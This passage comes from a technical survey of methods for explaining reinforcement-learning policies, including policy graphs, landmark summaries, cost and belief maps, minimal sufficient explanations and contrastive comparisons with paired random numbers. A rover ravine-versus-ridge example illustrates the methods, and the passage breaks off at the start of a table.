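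Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, let an algorithm choose the features. It produces an abstract policy graph, in which each node is a group of states that the policy treats alike and each arrow carries the probability of moving to another group. The algorithm needs the policy, its value function and a sample of transitions:

1. Discard any transition whose action the policy would not take.
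2. Group the remaining transitions by action.
3. Within each group, score every yes-or-no feature by how much it affects the value of the states.
4. Split the group with the highest score on that feature, and repeat until every score is below a threshold.
5. Calculate the probability of each arrow as the share of a group's transitions that lead to the next group.

The score for a feature f is:

importance(f) = | V₀ − V₁ | × √( p₀ × p₁ )

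V₀ and V₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. If half the states in a group have a full battery and average 4 hours to the goal, and the rest average 6, the full-battery feature scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. The features used in the splits determine exactly which states belong to each finished node, so they also describe it.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on a manufacturing problem in which making one item uses up others. With 15 items (32,768 states) and a sample of a tenth of the unfinished states, the method was right over 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered. A sample of 80% raised this to 98.7%. The number of states doubles with each added item, reaching about a billion in the largest problem, but the number of nodes in the graphs grew more slowly than the number of items.

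The graph's predictions of the policy's future actions were always right in deterministic versions of the problem, but in random versions they got steadily worse for steps further ahead. The graph treats the next node as depending only on the current one, which is not quite accurate when a node contains states with different likely futures.

Grouping by value is risky when a user cares about hazards. In the ravine example, the policy's action is "drive on" both in the ravine and on ridge cells 2 to 5, so all five states begin in one group. Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap between the best and second-best action, which here is 0.25 hours. If the sample covers the five states equally and each has its own feature, the algorithm separates ridge cells 5, 4 and 3, then stops. It leaves the ravine and the second ridge cell together because they are 3.75 and 4 hours from the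 goal, which gives a score of only 0.125, below the threshold. The resulting node has a 5% chance of leading to the stuck state, although the true chance is 10% in the ravine and zero on the ridge. The method allows measures other than value, and one that included the probability of getting stuck could separate the two states.

None of those tests showed whether people could read the graphs. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) did test users in *CAPS*, which presents a later method that also draws a policy as a graph. They report that people interpreted policies accurately 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% of the time with the next best method, though a score of 10% suggests that the competing explanation was close to useless for that task. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) published a version that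 adds descriptions in ordinary language to the graph.

### Summaries by subgoals

A user may not need a graph of every group of states if every run passes through the same few points. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) calls these policy landmarks, meaning facts that become true at some point in every run that reaches the goal. For a policy that takes a traveller to a flight, the landmarks might be reaching the station, then the airport, then the gate.

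The method finds landmarks without simulating anything. It converts the policy into a planning problem with no randomness, as follows:

1. List every state that the policy can reach.
2. Create one action for each of these states, which is available only when all the facts of that state are true.
3. Let that action make true every fact that any outcome of the policy's real action could make true, and never make a fact false.
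4. Give the problem to an existing program that finds the facts every possible plan requires, along with their order.

The simplified problem allows every run that the policy allows, and possibly more, so a fact that all its plans require must occur in every real run. Sreedharan and colleagues prove this, and also prove that the order the method gives the landmarks is correct. The method can miss some landmarks, but they describe a larger version, with a separate action for every possible transition, that captures all of them.

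On four standard planning problems, the summaries were much shorter than the policies. In one, Triangle Tireworld, the policies reached 3,973 states on average but had only about six landmarks, not counting facts about the start and the goal. The problem itself had none, because other policies could reach the goal by other routes. Similarly, driving through the ravine is a landmark of the planned policy but not of the problem, since a rover could take the ridge instead.

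The ravine example also shows the method's main weakness for anyone worried about risk, which is that a list of landmarks leaves out everything that only might go wrong. A landmark is a fact whose probability of ever occurring is 1. Only one run in eight reaches the stuck state, so that state is not a landmark, and the summary is "Start, ravine, goal". The list should appear alongside the serious states and their probabilities.

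To test whether people think in landmarks, Sreedharan and colleagues showed participants a travel policy or a parcel delivery policy and asked them to choose four of 13 facts for a summary. After excluding those who failed questions about the policy, the remaining 41 participants chose landmarks 125 of 164 times (76%), compared with about 42% expected from random choices. This is decent evidence that landmarks match what people would put in a summary, but the study did not test whether reading such a summary helps people predict the policy.

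Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer and a geologist might want different landmarks from the same rover. They also note that when there is little randomness, nearly every state becomes a landmark and the summary gets long. A user who wants more detail about one stretch can run the method again from a chosen landmark.

A list of landmarks also leaves out how to get safely from one to the next. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses landmarks to guide a planner and warns that reaching one carelessly can make later ones, or the goal itself, unreachable. A person who read the summary and improvised between the landmarks could have the same problem.

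With several agents, the information lost by averaging is again a problem. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) covers teams whose members each follow their own policy. Separate graphs for each member can mislead, because each member's most likely sequence may not be part of the team's most likely plan. Boggess et al. instead draw a Hasse diagram of each run, which shows the tasks, who did them, and an arrow wherever one task had to precede another.

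In the largest test problems, these diagrams had 7 to 20 nodes on average, while the separate graphs had 265 to 1,274. The diagrams are smaller partly because each covers a single run, while the graphs cover 100. But in a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with summaries based on the diagrams and 3.1 with the graphs, a statistically significant difference. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram as representative of future runs. This will not always work, because in their search-and-rescue problem with nine agents, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams.

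## Linking visits to rewards to justify an action

A visit map shows where a policy goes, but a planner chooses a policy for its cost. To connect the two, the explainer multiplies each state's visit frequency by the cost of one visit. The results add up to the policy's expected cost:

V = Σ d(s) × cost(s)

For the ravine policy, this gives 1 × 1 + 1.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 20 = 4.75 hours, the same figure the planner computed by working backwards from the goal.

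### From a visit map to a cost map

The identity holds because the hours in a run are the sum of the hours for each visit, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The explainer can therefore colour each state by its share of the expected total. Start contributes 21% of the expected hours, the ravine 26% and the stuck state 53%.

In this example, the cost map is the same as the map of hours because the planner's costs are hours. In other problems, the two differ. For example, if the planner's costs also included a rescue fee equivalent to 4 hours, the stuck state would contribute 3 hours of cost but still 2.5 hours of time.

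The visits and the value must use the same discounting. Multiplying the hours by visits discounted at 0.9 per step gives about 4.1, which is not the figure the ravine planner minimised. The cost must also depend only on the state and action, so if it varies with the next state, the explainer should use its average over the possible next states.

The same identity gives an action's value if the explainer counts the visits that follow the action. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) includes this version and attributes the underlying table of visits to Dayan (1993).

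A reader can also use a cost map to check how much the result depends on a particular number. The ravine route takes 2.25 hours plus 0.125 times the wait for rescue, so it would be no faster than the full ridge route if a rescue took 30 hours. But the map alone cannot justify choosing the ravine, because it contains nothing about the other actions.

### The fewest facts that prove an action best

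Khan and colleagues used the identity to write justifications in words. Their program fills in sentence templates, each of which reports how often an action is likely to lead to a particular group of states. There are three versions:

- The action leads there about λ times, which is higher (or lower) than any other action.
- The action leads there about λ times, which is as high (or low) as any other action.
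- The action leads there about λ times.

λ is the visit frequency, discounted if the planner uses discounting. The program uses the first version only if this frequency is much higher than the others. Khan and colleagues set the threshold at a factor of two.

In one example, they justify recommending a pair of computer science courses on the grounds that it is likely to take the student to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times", as high a frequency as any other choice gives. A student can reach that state only once, so 0.86 means an 86% chance. In the handwashing problem, they justify staying silent on the grounds that it leads to a state with no prompt about 12.71 times. That number exceeds 1 because the system can earn the reward for not prompting at many steps.

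A true sentence of this kind can also support a poor action. The full ridge route has the lowest possible chance of getting stuck, but it is still slower on average. Khan and colleagues therefore require an explanation to be sufficient, meaning that the listed facts prove the action best even if the reader assumes the worst about everything else. The value that the listed facts guarantee is:

V(E) = Σ λ(i) × r(i) + Σ λ(j) × r_min

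The first sum covers the groups of states in the explanation, with their true rewards r(i). The second covers the groups left out and assigns each the lowest possible reward, r_min. The explanation is sufficient if V(E) is higher than the value of every other action. It is minimal if no smaller set of facts would be sufficient.

The program finds a minimal sufficient explanation as follows:

1. Group the states by their reward.
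2. Calculate how often the recommended action leads to each group.
3. Calculate the gain from mentioning each group, λ × (r − r_min).
4. Add groups in order of gain, largest first, until V(E) exceeds the value of the next-best action.
5. Put each chosen group into a template.

In the ravine example, the rewards are negative hours and the lowest is −20, for a stuck rover. The table shows the calculation in hours and omits the goal because the run ends there.

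| Group | Visits | True hours | Hours assumed if left out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that take 1 hour | 2.25 | 2.25 | 45 | 42.75 |
| The state that takes 20 hours | 0.125 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

With no facts listed, a reader who assumes the worst would expect the trip to take 47.5 hours. Listing the one-hour states brings this down to 4.75 hours, which beats the 5.75 hours for taking the ridge. One fact is therefore enough: taking the ravine leads to one-hour states about 2.25 times, which is as low as any other action. (The ridge leads to them 3.25 times, so the margin is below a factor of two.)

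This explanation passes the test but never mentions that the rover can get stuck. A group with the lowest possible reward always has a gain of zero, because assuming the worst about it changes nothing, so a minimal explanation never needs to include it. Khan and colleagues suggest that information about dead ends is implicit in their explanations, since the best action would rarely lead to one, but the ravine example shows that readers can't rely on this.

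The explanations were short in both test problems. For course advising, 134 of 182 explanations needed one fact and the other 48 needed two, out of a maximum of four. For handwashing, no explanation across 382 starting states needed more than six of the 19 possible facts. Explanations tended to need more facts when the decision was close. In the course problem, the next-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best when one fact was enough, and 81% when two were needed. Given the policy and the next-best action, the program took about 1 second for course advising and 4 seconds for handwashing on a laptop of the time.

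Khan and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, does not change the explanation. This is useful for debugging, because a changed explanation then indicates a real change in the model. The proof assumes that the visit frequencies always add up to the same total. They do not in the ravine example, where some routes have more steps than others, so adding an hour to every state would penalise the longer routes.

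In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues criticise the test for two reasons. It assumes the worst about whatever it leaves out, which makes explanations longer, and it doesn't present the reasons against an action. Their version compares two actions by type of reward. It lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, then the fewest disadvantages that would outweigh those advantages if any one of them were removed.

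If the types are driving and waiting, the ravine route saves 3.75 hours of driving compared with the full ridge route but adds an average of 2.5 hours of waiting. The explanation would list both, which is much more useful to an operator worried about rescues. It also gives the kind of comparison that the students in Khan and colleagues' user study asked for.

Neither method can show that the planner's model is right. Khan, Poupart and Black accept in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that they can argue for an action only on the basis of the given probabilities and rewards. They think explanations are still worth giving, because the mathematics of finding the best policy is well established and the model is what experts need to check. Experts can use an explanation to decide which parts of the model to look at first.

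### Recording expected visits during learning

The flow equations require transition probabilities, which a Q-learning agent does not have. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) have the agent learn its expected visits alongside its Q-values. They call the result a belief map, H(s, a). Each state and action has its own map, which shows the visits the agent expects after taking that action in that state.

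After each step, the agent makes two matching updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [ 1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The second rule has the same form as the first, but replaces r with 1(s, a), which records a visit as a map with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else.

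Suppose a rover in the ravine has learned to expect 1 visit to the ravine and 0.1 to the stuck state. It has also learned that a stuck rover waits 20 hours, so its Q-value, in hours, is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. It then drives on and gets stuck. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the Q-value rises to 3 + 0.1 × (1 + 20 − 3) = 4.8. In the belief map, the ravine stays at 1 visit and the stuck state rises to 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19. Multiplying these visits by their hours gives 1 + 0.19 × 20 = 4.8, which still matches the Q-value.

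Yau and colleagues prove that this always happens, using induction. If Q and H both start at zero, they match before any learning. Now suppose they match after some number of updates. Multiplying the next update of H by the rewards gives:

(1 − α) × H(s, a)·R + α × [ R(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a*)·R ]

R is the map of rewards, and the dot means multiplying the two maps entry by entry and adding the results. By assumption, H(s, a)·R equals Q(s, a) and H(s′, a*)·R equals Q(s′, a*), so the expression is the next update of Q, and the tables still match after that update. Similar proofs cover Monte Carlo learning, which updates from complete runs, and double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables.

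The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. It guarantees that the two tables agree, but both could still be wrong. The rover's figure of 4.8 hours is well above the true 3.75, and its belief map is wrong to the same extent.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three standard problems. The first was a simplified blackjack game in which the player can only hit (take a card) or stick. The result of sticking depends on the dealer's hand, so they added separate end states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust to make the reward depend on the state. They trained the agent on 500,000 games.

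For a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for hitting was brightest at 10, where every run begins. It had a second peak at 20, because many cards are worth ten, and was fainter at low totals, which fewer sequences of cards can reach. The map showed that the agent would keep hitting until it had a high total, which is sensible play.

In cartpole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues divided the positions and speeds of the cart and pole into 162 combinations. When they multiplied the belief maps by the rewards, they recovered the Q-table, apart from rounding errors, as the theorem predicts.

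In the taxi problem, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in a trip, the map overlaid several possible routes, including the outward and return journeys. As the taxi moved, these narrowed to a single shortest path. Subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one showed where the resulting futures differed. In one case, the two actions led to different routes that Yau and colleagues call equally good, although the learned values were 7.71 and 7.08. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in the same state.

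The taxi maps are hard to interpret as visit counts because the main text gives a discount factor of 1 and the supplement gives 0.9. At 0.9, later parts of the route would look fainter even if the taxi always completed the trip.

### What a Q-value cannot reveal

Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can recover these maps afterwards from the Q-values alone. In their example, an agent chooses between two states, each offering one action worth 2 and another worth 1. Both routes are therefore worth 2, so a value of 2 at the start doesn't show which one the agent expects to take.

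The ravine has a similar ambiguity. An expected 3.75 hours from the ravine could mean 1.25 hours of driving plus a one-in-eight chance of a 20-hour wait, or a slow but safe drive that averages 3.75 hours. The Q-value cannot distinguish the two because the sum is the same.

They go further in their theorem, where they claim that recovery is impossible in any problem with more than one optimal policy. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), one reviewer thought the proof was only a single counterexample, which would show that recovery is not always possible, rather than that it never is. That objection seems right, although the counterexample is enough to rule out any general method that uses only Q-values.

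Simulation is still possible under this argument. In the two-route example, someone who knows the transitions and how the agent breaks ties can run the policy and see where it goes. An explainer with the planner's model can get the expected visits from rollouts or the flow equations, without any records from planning. If the planner has solved its model exactly, its values are based on these same visits, so a separate belief map would add nothing.

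An MCTS planner instead values an action by averaging the results of the search simulations that tried it. The matching map would therefore show the average visits in those simulations, including the part of each that follows the default rule. These averages show what the planner's estimate was based on.

### Why belief maps and simulations can disagree

For a learned policy, a belief map shows the visits that the agent's values are based on, while a forward simulation shows what the policy does in whatever environment the explainer runs it in.

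In cartpole, the belief map was much more spread out than the simulated path. The simulator has no randomness, so a run from the same starting point always follows the same path. Yau and colleagues think the belief map spreads out because the agent sees only which of the 162 combinations it is in, and each covers many slightly different positions. Small differences in the pole's position soon lead to large differences in its movement, so the agent's experience from one combination includes many futures. Neither picture is wrong here, and the belief map reflects the agent's coarse view of the problem.

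The blackjack comparison revealed a fault in a second agent, which Yau and colleagues trained on a small, fixed set of stored games. They compared its belief map with a simulation for a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, assuming the agent hit. The map overstated the chance of going bust, which explains why this agent tended to stick early. Simulated games would show the agent's cautious play, but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

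A rover could make the same mistake. Suppose it learns about the ravine from only ten logged hours there, in which it reached the goal five times, stayed in the ravine twice and got stuck three times. Once its estimates from this log settle, it will expect 1.25 visits to the ravine and 0.375 to the stuck state, or 8.75 hours in total. It will therefore take the ridge and stay on it.

An ordinary simulation shows the rover on the ridge but not why it is there. If the explainer forces the rover's first move into the ravine, a simulation with the true probabilities shows it getting stuck in one run in eight, which makes its choice of the ridge look foolish. The belief map for the ravine shows it getting stuck in three runs in eight. A developer who sees both results can tell that the rover chose sensibly from bad data and needs more experience of the ravine.

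It is unclear how often such mismatches matter in practice. One NeurIPS reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) said that simulating the agent is easy and that, without a mismatch, they could not see what the method offered beyond that. The reviewer accepted that the blackjack case showed a mismatch but considered it engineered, and wanted evidence from realistic problems. The meta-review also lists the assumed mismatch as a major assumption that the paper needed to state at the outset and test.

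Another reviewer asked how to confirm that the maps show what an agent intends, and suggested building an agent whose intentions are known in advance or using a map to change an agent's behaviour. The theorem partly addresses this by proving that the map matches the Q-values. But "intention" is a strong word for a table of expected visits, and Yau and colleagues did not test whether the maps help people understand or correct an agent.

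### Memory and deep networks

Belief maps also take a lot of memory, as a reviewer pointed out. A Q-table holds one number for each state-action pair, while H holds an entire map for each pair, so H's size is the square of the Q-table's. For cartpole, the Q-table has 324 numbers and H has about 105,000. The course-advising problem has about 2.5 billion pairs, so a complete H would need around six billion billion numbers.

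A neural network can estimate the maps instead, as in deep Q-learning, where a network replaces the Q-table. In cartpole, the network for the belief map had about 60 times as many weights as the network for the Q-values. A match is also no longer guaranteed, because the proof requires both tables to start at zero and networks start from random weights. Yau and colleagues argue that a well-configured network will still learn a good approximation, and their taxi maps from deep Q-learning were fuzzier but similar. They warn that an inaccurate map could lead someone to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and make a harmful correction.

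They consider the method best suited to small problems that are easy to draw. For larger ones, they propose mapping concepts that people recognise instead of individual states. For example, a chess program might explain a move by predicting a pinned knight, but they did not test this.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, note that nobody has shown that methods of this kind scale to complex environments. They split each Q-value by time instead of by state, so the network predicts the reward at each of the next few steps and the total reward after that. This takes far fewer outputs than a map of every state. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way, and the retrained agents approached the originals' performance.

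For the ravine policy, the expected hours from successive decisions are 1, 1, 2.2, 0.44 and so on, for a total of 4.75. Nearly half the total comes from the third step, when a rover may start waiting for rescue. A reader can see from these numbers when the delay is likely to occur, but not that getting stuck causes it.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to any outcome the user chooses, including the probability of an event at each future step. An operator could ask for the chance that a rescue begins at each step, which is 10% at the third step and 2% at the fourth. The agent learns these figures directly from experience, which avoids the errors that build up in rollouts from a learned model.

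## Comparing the planned action with an alternative

A cost map of the ravine route shows where the rover spends the 4.75 hours, but an operator who asks "why not the ridge?" also needs to know what would happen on the ridge. The explainer can simulate the ridge route too, but it must first specify what the rover does after reaching the ridge.

### What happens after the alternative action

"Take the ridge" can mean a one-step or a sustained alternative. In the one-step alternative, the rover takes the ridge at Start and then returns to the planned policy, which sends it down into the ravine. The trip averages 5.75 hours, with the usual 12.5% chance of getting stuck. In the sustained alternative, the rover stays on the ridge for the whole trip, which takes 6 hours and carries no risk.

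The operator probably meant the second. The answer "the ridge is an hour slower and no safer" is true of the one-step alternative, but it is a straw man because the operator had a stronger proposal in mind.

This straw man is easy to produce by accident. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the usual approach in planning, which is to build a hypothetical plan that includes the user's suggestion and compare it with the original. If the suggestion is recorded only as "take the ridge at Start", the planner will optimise everything after that and produce the 5.75-hour trip through the ravine.

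Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, work through a one-step comparison on a small grid. Their robot moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. At one square, the expected remaining distance after trying to move east is 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666, or about 5.67 moves. After trying to move south it is about 9.67, so they score the difference as 4. But both calculations use 6.666 as the remaining distance when the robot fails to move, which is correct only if it then follows the best policy and goes east. A robot that kept trying to go south would take about 4.4 moves longer than the planned route. The difference between 4 and 4.4 is small, but it has the same cause as the gap in the ravine example.

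COViz, a tool by Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, draws one-step alternatives. They demonstrated it on a simulated car in motorway traffic. At every state in a run, the program does the following:

1. Save the state of the simulator.
2. Force the agent to take an alternative action, by default the one it ranks second.
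3. Let the agent's own policy take over for a fixed number of steps (seven in their studies).
4. Restore the saved state and continue with the action the agent prefers.

The viewer sees both futures in one video, with the alternative car as a red rectangle that starts on top of the real one and moves away from it. The program shows the states from which the two futures' final states differ most in value.

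This display is easy to follow, but Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that a single changed action often makes little difference because the agent can reverse it. When they tried selecting states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, the agent returned to its original path so quickly that the two videos were almost identical. They suggest that future work could force a sequence of actions.

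In the ravine example, COViz would show one rover entering the ravine at once and the other entering it an hour later. If the two rovers' outcomes are sampled independently, exactly one rover gets stuck in 22% of pairs. A viewer could easily conclude from such a pair that one route is much safer, although the risk is the same. The score for choosing which states to show has a different problem. After seven steps, both rovers have almost certainly reached the goal, so their final states are worth the same even if one of them waited 20 hours. The score is better suited to motorway driving, which has no destination, than to a trip with a goal.

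One-step alternatives are useful for some questions. For example, an operator who plans to steer by hand for an hour and then hand back control needs the 5.75-hour figure. The explainer therefore has to find out which alternative the user means. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people infer the intended alternative when the questioner doesn't state it. They gave 15 short scenarios to 200 people in four groups. One group chose what the questioner had in mind, and the other three judged what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, and what could have happened instead, respectively. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next).

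This is some evidence against assuming that a user means the most similar alternative. The agent's second choice is also a doubtful guess, because it depends on the agent's values, not on what the user expected. If asking the user is impractical, the explainer can show both readings of the ridge in only two lines.

### Difference maps

A difference map subtracts the visit frequencies of one policy from those of another. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) notes that researchers usually compare policies by their performance, or by the places they visit where the environment permits it. A difference map in hours does both, because its entries add up to the difference in expected trip time:

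V(alternative) − V(planned) = Σ [ d(alternative, s) − d(planned, s) ] × hours(s)

For the two readings of "take the ridge", the maps are as follows. Positive figures mean that the alternative spends more there.

| State | One step, visits | One step, hours | Sustained, visits | Sustained, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ridge 2 to 5, in total | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
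| Ravine | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −2.5 |
| Total | | +1 | | +1.25 |

The one-step map has a single coloured cell, which correctly shows that the detour achieves nothing. The sustained map shows the actual trade-off, which is 5 more hours on the ridge against 3.75 fewer hours in the ravine or waiting for rescue. The two totals differ by only a quarter of an hour, so reporting only the totals would hide how different the alternatives are.

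A difference map needs a colour scale with a neutral middle, such as blue for fewer visits, white for no change and red for more. But white can have two causes. In the one-step map, the stuck state is white because both policies reach it equally often, while ridge cells 2 to 5 are white because neither policy goes there. An operator could read the white stuck state as "no danger". Keeping the ordinary visit map's symbol for serious states and printing both probabilities beside it, as in "Stuck: 12.5% either way", is safer.

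Where the flow equations are available, the explainer can solve them for each policy and subtract the results to get the exact difference, whereas rollouts give only an estimate. If the explainer runs each policy 1,000 times, the 95% margin of error on the difference at the stuck state is about 0.03 visits, nearly a quarter of the true visit frequency. The one-step map could then show a pale red or blue patch by chance where the policies don't differ.

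### Giving both policies the same luck

Paired simulation reduces this noise by running both policies with the same random numbers. If the ravine is treacherous in one run, it is treacherous for both rovers, and only the difference between their choices remains. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over M pairs:

Var(difference) = [ Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀) ] / M

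Y₁ is the result of the alternative and Y₀ is the result of the planned policy in the same pair of runs. If the runs are independent, the covariance of Y₁ and Y₀ is zero. If the shared random numbers make the two results rise and fall together, the covariance is positive and the difference Y₁ − Y₀ is less noisy.

Running both policies with the same random seeds can make the estimated difference between them much more precise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compares two tax policies, one with a universal basic income and one without, in a simulated economy of 100 households, using 22 shared seeds. In one comparison, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality. Treating the runs as independent gave a 95% interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which left the direction of the effect unclear. Analysing them as pairs narrowed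 the interval to −0.052 to −0.027. When the two policies have similar variances, pairing gives the same precision as 1 / (1 − ρ) times as many independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between the paired results.

The benefit depends on how much the policies have in common. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports savings of 38-fold and 3-fold in simulations of a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth. The paired results for deaths were less correlated when the programme reached 90% of women than when it reached 10%, because the wider programme changed more of what happened in the simulation.

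Pairing doesn't help when comparing the ravine with the full ridge route, because the ridge always takes 6 hours and its covariance with anything is therefore zero. The explainer needs about 680 runs of the ravine and one of the ridge to estimate the difference to within half an hour.

Comparing the plan with the one-step alternative could benefit greatly from shared random numbers, since both rovers go through the same ravine. But giving both runs the same seed may not be enough. Suppose the simulator draws one random number at every step, even when the outcome is certain. The planned rover uses its second number for its first hour in the ravine. The other rover uses its second number on the ridge and its third for its first hour in the ravine. The rovers then use different numbers for the same event from that point on, and the correlation between their trip times is only 0.2.

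Buffalo and colleagues trace this fault to generators that produce numbers in sequence, so that one extra draw changes every number after it. (The wildfire simulator whose weather changed with the policy had a similar problem.) They instead calculate each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "first hour in the ravine", which stays the same however many draws came before it. With these labels, the one-step alternative takes exactly 1 hour longer in every pair, so a single pair gives the right answer.

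| Random numbers for the one-step comparison | Correlation | Pairs needed for a margin of half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | about 1,350 |
| Same seed, one draw per step | 0.2 | about 1,080 |
| Labelled by hour spent in the ravine | 1 | 1 |

They also suggest checking for misaligned numbers by comparing a simulation with a copy that differs only by some extra, irrelevant draws. Any difference in the results means the numbers are misaligned, but identical results don't prove that they are aligned.

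Pairing can also make the noise worse. Suppose the alternative is a second ravine with the same odds as the first, and a low random number means reaching the goal in one ravine but getting stuck in the other. The rovers tend to have opposite outcomes, with a correlation of −0.17, and the comparison needs 17% more pairs than it would with independent runs. Sharma's general rule is that pairing reduces noise when the correlation is positive, has no effect when it is zero and adds noise when it is negative. The explainer can measure the correlation in a first batch of pairs before deciding whether to use pairing. The final analysis must then use the differences within pairs because, as *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out, runs that share random numbers are not independent samples.

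The quality of the pairing affects only the noise in an average, but it can completely change what a single pair appears to show. Suppose the planned rover got stuck in its first hour in the ravine, and we want to know whether it would also have got stuck if it had taken the ridge for an hour and then descended. If the random draw is labelled "first hour in the ravine", the alternative run reuses it and the rover certainly gets stuck. If the draw is labelled "ravine, second hour of the trip", the alternative run uses a new one and the rover gets stuck one time in eight. Both versions have exactly the same transition probabilities, so we cannot tell from the planner's model which is right.

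Buffalo and colleagues argue that what counts as the same event is a modelling choice that nobody can automate. Labelling events by attempt makes sense if the danger is loose ground that will catch whichever rover crosses it first, while labelling by time suits falling rock. The rule that turns a random number into an outcome also matters. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses Gumbel-max, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. Under this rule, an outcome changes only if the new action makes the replacement relatively more likely. The simpler method of dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals doesn't guarantee this. An explainer who shows side-by-side runs should therefore present them as illustrations and base any claim about risk on the averages.

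### Turning the user's suggestion into a policy

To simulate a sustained alternative, the explainer needs an action for every state the alternative might reach, and users rarely supply that many. A user of van der Waa and colleagues' grid world might ask why the agent moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. Their method fills in the rest by adding two sets of values:

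Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the values the agent learned. Q_I adds a bonus to the actions in the user's question, large enough to beat the agent's own preference. Choosing the action with the highest Q_f gives the alternative policy. The bonus fades with distance from the state where the user asked the question, according to the weight:

w(s) = exp( −(distance / σ)² )

The larger σ is, the longer the agent follows the suggestion before returning to its learned policy. The agent may also depart from the suggestion where doing so brings more reward in the long run. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this an advantage over forcing the exact actions, because the result is closer to what the agent would do.

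The user never sees σ, but it determines whether the answer shows the rover staying on the ridge or descending from it. At Start, the ridge needs a bonus of more than 1 hour to beat the ravine, and at the first ridge cell, staying needs more than 0.25 hours to beat descending. Suppose each unweighted bonus is 10% larger than the gap it has to close, and the first ridge cell is at distance 1. With σ = 2, the weighted bonus there is 0.21 hours, so the rover descends, and the answer is 5.75 hours with a risk of getting stuck. With σ = 4, the weighted bonus is 0.26 hours, so the rover stays on the ridge, and the answer is 6 hours without that risk.

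(The formula printed in their paper sets the bonus from the difference in immediate reward. At Start, that difference is zero because both actions take 1 hour. The figures here use the gap in Q-values, which is what the method needs if the bonus is to overcome the agent's preference.)

Van der Waa and colleagues simulate both policies and translate the states into terms a user would recognise, such as "in the forest" or "next to a trap". The explanation then lists what happens under one policy but not the other. To get a single path for each policy, they suggest following the most probable transition at every step, although they mention that a full probability model of the visits could replace this path.

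In the ravine example, the most probable paths are "Start, ravine, goal" and "Start, ridge, goal". The first takes 2 hours and the second 6, so the ravine appears to save 4 hours, but on average it saves 1.25. Neither path includes getting stuck, so the comparison would make even the sustained alternative look much worse than it is. Averaging over many rollouts avoids this problem, and the explainer can still use the translated terms to label the averages.

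### When the user draws a path

Users can draw the alternative themselves on a map. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) applies this to a robot searching for a missing person whose location is unknown. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an MDP to problems where the state isn't fully known. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it as observations arrive.

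The method turns the drawn path into a fixed list of moves and compares its feature expectations with those of the planned policy. Feature expectations are discounted visit frequencies for things that matter to the user, such as finding the person or visiting a place of interest. They add up to the policy's value when each is weighted by its reward. The same is true of the frequencies in a cost map, but here they are also averaged over every place the person might be.

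In their first case, finding the person is worth 500 and visiting a marked cell is worth 3.

| Policy | Marked cell | Person found | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
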